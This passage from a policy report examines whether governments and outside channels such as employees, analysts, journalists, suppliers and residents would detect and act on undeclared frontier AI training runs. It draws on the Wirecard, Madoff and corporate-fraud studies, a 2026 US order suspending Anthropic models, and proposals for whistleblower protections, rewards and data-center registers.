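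Other changes reduced CAISI's independence. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center, now called CAISSI, had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office.

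Critics fear that the White House could now soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Both could be right, because a larger CAISI that answers to the White House would understand more about frontier models but have less freedom to raise a problem that the president's staff wanted to ignore.

### France and Germany tried to narrow the EU's rules

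France, Germany and Italy showed a similar reluctance before the AI Office existed. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, they circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a potential national champion, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral.

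The three governments did not succeed, and the Act that emerged in December 2023 placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. If they had succeeded, the AI Office might have had no duty to enforce against an undeclared run, and later observers might have blamed the office for not acting.

This was ordinary lobbying by elected governments, and their worry about burdening young European companies was reasonable. The outcome suggests an advantage of sharing control among many governments. Most EU countries have no frontier developer, so they lose little if the AI Office investigates one. The US government, by contrast, would have to order an investigation of American developers while wanting them to win.

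### The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models

The strongest evidence against a general unwillingness to act is an order BIS issued to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

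Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The warning apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

This case shows that Washington does sometimes act against its own AI companies. The government disrupted a leading American developer during the race with China, on evidence that the developer considered thin. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of models.

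The episode reveals less about willingness to search. Officials reacted to a tip about a model already on sale, and they were concerned about its hacking ability, not how Anthropic had trained it. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Some of them then pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, and the models became available again on 1 July.

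Hostility to Anthropic may also have contributed to the June order. The Defense Department had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration deny any connection, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

OpenAI's experience supports the security explanation, because the company was on much better terms with Washington than Anthropic and still faced a restriction. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration approved a broad release in early July. The two companies' treatment differed in severity, perhaps because they behaved differently. An official quoted by Axios said the administration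 had first asked Anthropic to pause its release and failed to persuade it.

### Willingness is selective

These events fit a government that will act on some dangers, and for or against some companies, better than they fit one that is always reluctant. It moved within days when officials feared cyberattacks, and in the same month it defended xAI. The contrast can't prove favouritism, because the two matters involved different laws and departments, but it does show that a developer's chance of facing enforcement depends on more than the evidence against it.

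Whether a government wants to find an undeclared training run may depend on how dangerous officials think the model will be. If they believed it could hack banks, they would probably want to find it. If the developer had merely failed to send a notice about an ordinary commercial model, they would have much less reason to care. A reporting rule is most useful before anyone knows how dangerous a model will be, but political interest in enforcing it is likely to be lowest then.

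Unpredictable enforcement may deter some violations, because no company can be sure of staying in favour. But it also encourages companies to cultivate good relations with the president's staff instead of working on compliance. Laws that require the same records from every developer would reduce that incentive, because an agency would collect the records before anyone knew whose would look bad.

Outsiders could test whether the government is selective by comparing how it treats similar models from different developers, but they currently lack the information to do so. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement it made in September to settle a records lawsuit.

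### Governments watch prized firms closely

A government that values a company also has reasons to know it well. It may want to protect the company from foreign spies, secure its own supply, or hear about financial trouble early. On this view, a national champion is the firm least able to hide a large training run. The argument is partly convincing because the Defense Department's use of Grok and the NSA's tests already bring officials into close contact with developers. Those officials would probably notice a model much more capable than anything its developer had declared.

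But this kind of attention is mostly about the company's success. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, 14 of them in 2019 and 2020, when the company was one of Germany's most prominent. Yet poor coordination inside BaFin left its accounting team unaware of relevant press articles, even some that had sent the share price down sharply. Information reached the ministry more reliably than it reached the people who could have used it to question the accounts. In Fuzhou, Xiao knew the mining company better than any inspector did, and he used that knowledge to hide the company.

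The four-step chain from the beginning gives a sense of the trade-off. With the original invented figures, the government recognised 27% of undeclared runs and acted on 19%. Suppose that close contact with a prized developer raises the chances of the first three steps to 95%, 90% and 90%, but that the government's attachment to the firm cuts the chance of action from 70% to 20%. Then it would recognise

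0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 77%

of the runs and act on only about 15%. It would know almost three times as much and do slightly less.

The extra knowledge could still matter later, because a new administration, a court or a parliamentary inquiry could use files that the old leadership had ignored, if officials kept them. Phone calls and informal briefings leave much less of a record. Requiring officials to record their contacts with developers and ministers would make it riskier for a government to know and do nothing, though it would not make the government willing to act.

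## Who finds violations when regulators do not?

Outsiders exposed several of the violations described so far. University researchers measured Volkswagen's emissions on the road, journalists questioned Wirecard's accounts, and lawyers published thermal images of xAI's turbines in Memphis. A few cases can't show how often outsiders expose violations, but economists have counted who uncovers fraud at large American companies.

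### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the frivolous ones, and read about 800 news articles on each case to find out whose actions first led to the exposure. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

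In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases and gives the nearest equivalent for AI training.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Nearest equivalent for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | The developer's staff |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | Rivals and investors who gain from exposure |
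| Financial analysts | About 14% | Private analysts such as Epoch AI |
| Regulators of other matters | 13% | Air, water and energy agencies |
| The press | 13% | The press |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Outside auditors of AI developers |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | The AI regulator |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% | Lawyers for residents or customers |

The SEC polices securities fraud, yet regulators with other jobs exposed nearly twice as many cases because they came across evidence in their ordinary work. An air agency could expose an undeclared AI site in the same way if its staff knew that an AI regulator would want to hear about it. The press did better in big cases, and its share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. That is encouraging for frontier AI, because reporters follow its developers closely.

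These figures cover only the frauds that somebody found. To estimate the rest, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large listed companies had used Andersen, and after Enron they all came under suspicion. New auditors, journalists and short sellers went through their books. Earlier research had found that Andersen's clients were no more prone to misreporting than other companies. If more old frauds then surfaced among them, the extra scrutiny was the likely reason. So

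share of frauds normally found ≤ (rate of exposure at other companies) / (rate of exposure at former Andersen clients)

The ratio equals the share of frauds caught in normal times if the extra scrutiny caught every fraud, and overstates that share if it missed some. The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so at least two frauds in three probably stayed hidden in normal times.

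Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of the share of frauds that the SEC exposed by itself. It exposed about 11 of the 216 known frauds, or 5%. If those were a third of all frauds, it exposed less than 2% of the total. A frontier data center is much harder to hide than a false entry in a ledger, so this estimate is a poor guide to whether a regulator would miss an undeclared site. It is more relevant to what a developer does inside a known site.

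### Employees know most and risk most

Someone who works on a training run knows its size and purpose without having to investigate anything. Many people do, which should make secrecy difficult. If 200 employees know about an undeclared run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

But if each employee has only a 0.2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does falls to 33%. Anything that makes the whole staff slightly more nervous about reporting therefore greatly reduces the chance that anyone will.

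Employees who report wrongdoing have reason to be nervous. Among the employees in the fraud study who gave their names, 82% said that they were fired, quit under duress or lost much of their role as a result. AI developers can also discourage criticism financially. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

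People who work with a developer can report violations to the EU's AI Office through its Whistleblower Tool. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and anyone can use the Complaint Tool for AI systems that the office supervises. The European Commission promises to treat all reports confidentially. Confidentiality protects an employee in San Francisco only as long as the employer can't guess who wrote the report, because the Commission has no power over a dismissal in California.

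American law mostly protects people who report that a company has broken a law, which leaves a gap for AI. California's SB 53 protects a warning about danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, but the law doesn't require developers to announce training runs, so a developer that keeps quiet about one doesn't violate it. A duty to declare large runs would inform the regulator and also give employees a clear violation to report, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

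The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill had not moved since it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, last updated in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections.

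Employees can also go public, though this draws attention sooner than it produces results. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a major reason for talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

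### What people outside the company can see

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers shows how much private analysts can find without legal powers. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 large US sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the same figure and notes that Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. By late November 2026, the catalogue had estimates for 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing hardware, and its coverage has since reached the 46% mentioned earlier.

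The work combines ordinary sources. When Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. To estimate a site's power, they count its cooling units and measure the fans. Their estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value where they had another source to compare against. They once got an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

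Sales records and company reports reveal more than images do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. If those 3.4 million chips were all as fast as an H100, they could support more than 20 of the 100-day runs described earlier. Most of them probably belong to companies with nothing to hide, but outsiders cannot confirm that. Even a complete map of sites and owners would often leave out the tenants.

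Epoch AI publishes its estimates, so an agency could use them for free. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Competitors and suppliers could detect some of what satellites miss. A rival may notice that a developer has hired a team for training infrastructure or bought up chips, and it has a motive to report this because it would benefit from an investigation. The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 apparently began with a warning from Amazon, which is both a supplier and an investor. But suppliers that report a customer may lose its business. In the fraud study, half of the auditors who exposed a client lost the account within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. A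 cloud provider that reported its largest customer would run the same risk.

Residents see the construction traffic and hear the turbines. They can also sue under the Clean Air Act, as the NAACP did in Southaven. AI law offers them little so far. In the autumn of 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law could deter recklessness, but people can sue for damages only after someone is hurt, and an undeclared training run may be finished long before then.

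### How much do extra channels help?

Suppose five channels (employees, analysts, journalists, suppliers and residents) each have a 30% chance of detecting an undeclared run. These are invented figures again. If the channels work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%.

Five poor detectors together do well, and eight weaker ones, each catching only 20% of runs, would do equally well. Shortages of skill or money in any one place therefore matter less when many others are looking.

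Now suppose there is an even chance that the government will ignore whatever they find. The chance of action is

0.83 × 0.5 ≈ 42%.

Doubling the number of channels to ten raises detection to 97% but action only to 49%. More channels can never raise action above 50%, because the authority acts on the evidence only half the time, just as extra agencies could never raise it above 70% in the earlier example. Adding a second authority, with an independent 50% chance of acting on the same evidence, would help much more. Both would refuse only a quarter of the time, so the original five channels would lead to action in 62% of cases.

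| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| Five channels, one authority | 83% | 42% |
| Ten channels, one authority | 97% | 49% |
| Five channels, two authorities | 83% | 62% |
| Five channels that can fail together, one authority | 58% | 29% |

The last row drops the assumption of independence, which is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI finds many sites through news reports, reporters rely on employees, and confidentiality agreements can bind several groups at once. Suppose a developer manages to silence everyone 40% of the time, and otherwise each channel has a 50% chance. Each still detects 30% of runs on average, but together they now detect only

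0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 58%.

The calculation is also too pessimistic because it treats the government's willingness to act as fixed. A government can ignore a confidential tip more easily than a front-page story, so channels that publish what they find may raise the odds of action as well as detection.

### Madoff: the warnings arrived and the SEC did not check them

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, confessed to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated how the agency had handled earlier warnings. He reported in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that it had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and knew of two sceptical articles in the financial press. One complainant wrote in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, titled "The World's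 Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

The SEC did respond, with three examinations and two investigations. What it needed to do was ask an independent institution whether Madoff's trades had taken place. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the depository that keeps track of who owns US securities, but they got them from Madoff instead of the depository.
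- Examiners in a later case drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In a parallel examination, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no trading in the period. The official who received the answer did not follow it up.
- After the 2005 complaint, investigators learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, and took no further steps.

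The two later examinations were almost identical, and different offices ran them at the same time without knowing it until Madoff told one of the teams.

Kotz's evidence mostly points to poor capacity. The staff were inexperienced, did not understand the analysis in the most detailed complaint, and concentrated on a lesser offence, trading ahead of clients' orders. Kotz found no improper financial ties and no interference by senior officials. Still, Madoff's status seems to have had some effect. HuffPost's *Madoff Claimed He Was "On The Short List"* reports that a senior examiner reminded junior colleagues that Madoff was "a very well-connected, powerful, person", and that one of them took this as a reason not to push too hard. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* adds that superiors discouraged investigators from widening their inquiry.

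If each of the six complaints to the SEC about Madoff had had an independent 30% chance of success, there would have been an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. They weren't independent, because the SEC handled all of them and made the same mistake each time. Several private firms with no power to demand records looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. The SEC's examinations also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant clients that the agency had looked at his firm.

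An AI agency would repeat the 1992 mistake if it answered a tip about an undeclared run by asking only the developer for records.

### Remedies and their costs

Kotz's draft recommendations would have given the SEC something close to a duty to answer tips. Staff would have had to log each tip, assess it by a deadline, have someone with relevant experience review it, and record who decided to drop it and why. Whenever a complaint alleged fraud, they would also have had to check a sample of the accused firm's data with third parties. The expense looks modest for an AI agency. If it received 500 tips a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about five people, though that is an eighth of the AI Office's safety unit. Officials could still send everyone a polite refusal, but a signed refusal makes it harder for a government to claim later that it never knew. Telling a complainant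 too much, however, could warn the developer or expose a company that turns out to be innocent.

*Rewards* have the best evidence behind them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This happens most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The difference remained after they controlled for regulation and company hierarchy, and frivolous suits were no more common in health care. They found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although their data covered only roughly the first two years. Protection from retaliation may be necessary but not sufficient.

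A reward for reporting an undeclared run would have to come out of a fine, since the government loses no money that it could recover. An informant who received 15% of the €600 million maximum fine for the firm in the earlier example would get €90 million. Even 30% of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, much less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked. Large rewards could tempt an employee to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it, or to copy confidential files as proof.

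False accusations are a problem even when informants are usually careful. Suppose one developer in twenty hides a run, and that a guilty developer attracts a tip 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. The chance that an accused developer is guilty is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Because three in four accusations would be wrong, an agency should begin with checks that place little burden on the developer, such as reviewing electricity use or a cloud invoice, before it demands source code.

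*Public registers* of data centers would help nearly every outside channel. If a register named the owner, the main tenants and the power supply, analysts would not have to guess them from cooling fans, and residents would know whom to question. But registers would add paperwork, and the information in them could help rivals work out a developer's plans and give thieves or saboteurs a list of targets. For the largest sites, much of that information is already public, because Epoch AI publishes their locations and sizes. The names of tenants are more sensitive. A government could keep them in a part of the register that only regulators can read, but journalists and analysts would then still be missing the detail they most lack.

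*Private suits* can proceed when the government is unwilling to act, as the xAI case has shown so far. They are slow, and some plaintiffs will sue to extract a settlement or obstruct a competitor. A suit over training would also require a developer to show its opponents some of its records, so a court would have to restrict who could read them. In US federal courts, a plaintiff normally needs a concrete injury, and it is hard to say whom an undeclared run has injured. Congress could avoid that difficulty by letting informants sue on the government's behalf, as the False Claims Act does. But under that Act the government can ask a court to dismiss the case over the informant's objection, so such a suit would be weakest when the government was unwilling to act.

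That leaves a second agency that answers to someone else. An office under the same president or minister adds little, because one instruction can stop both. American states, the EU and courts are more independent, but each has limits. A state may want the data center as much as the federal government does, and the EU's powers depend on a model reaching its market. The developer would face two sets of questions, and two agencies would hold its secrets, which roughly doubles the opportunities for a leak. The agencies would also have to share what they know, or they could repeat the SEC's mistake of running the same examination twice.

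Congress could remove the American version of this safeguard by overriding state AI laws. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Developers fairly complain that they must meet many different sets of rules. A single federal standard could solve that problem and still let states enforce it, so they could act even if federal regulators chose to ignore a violation.
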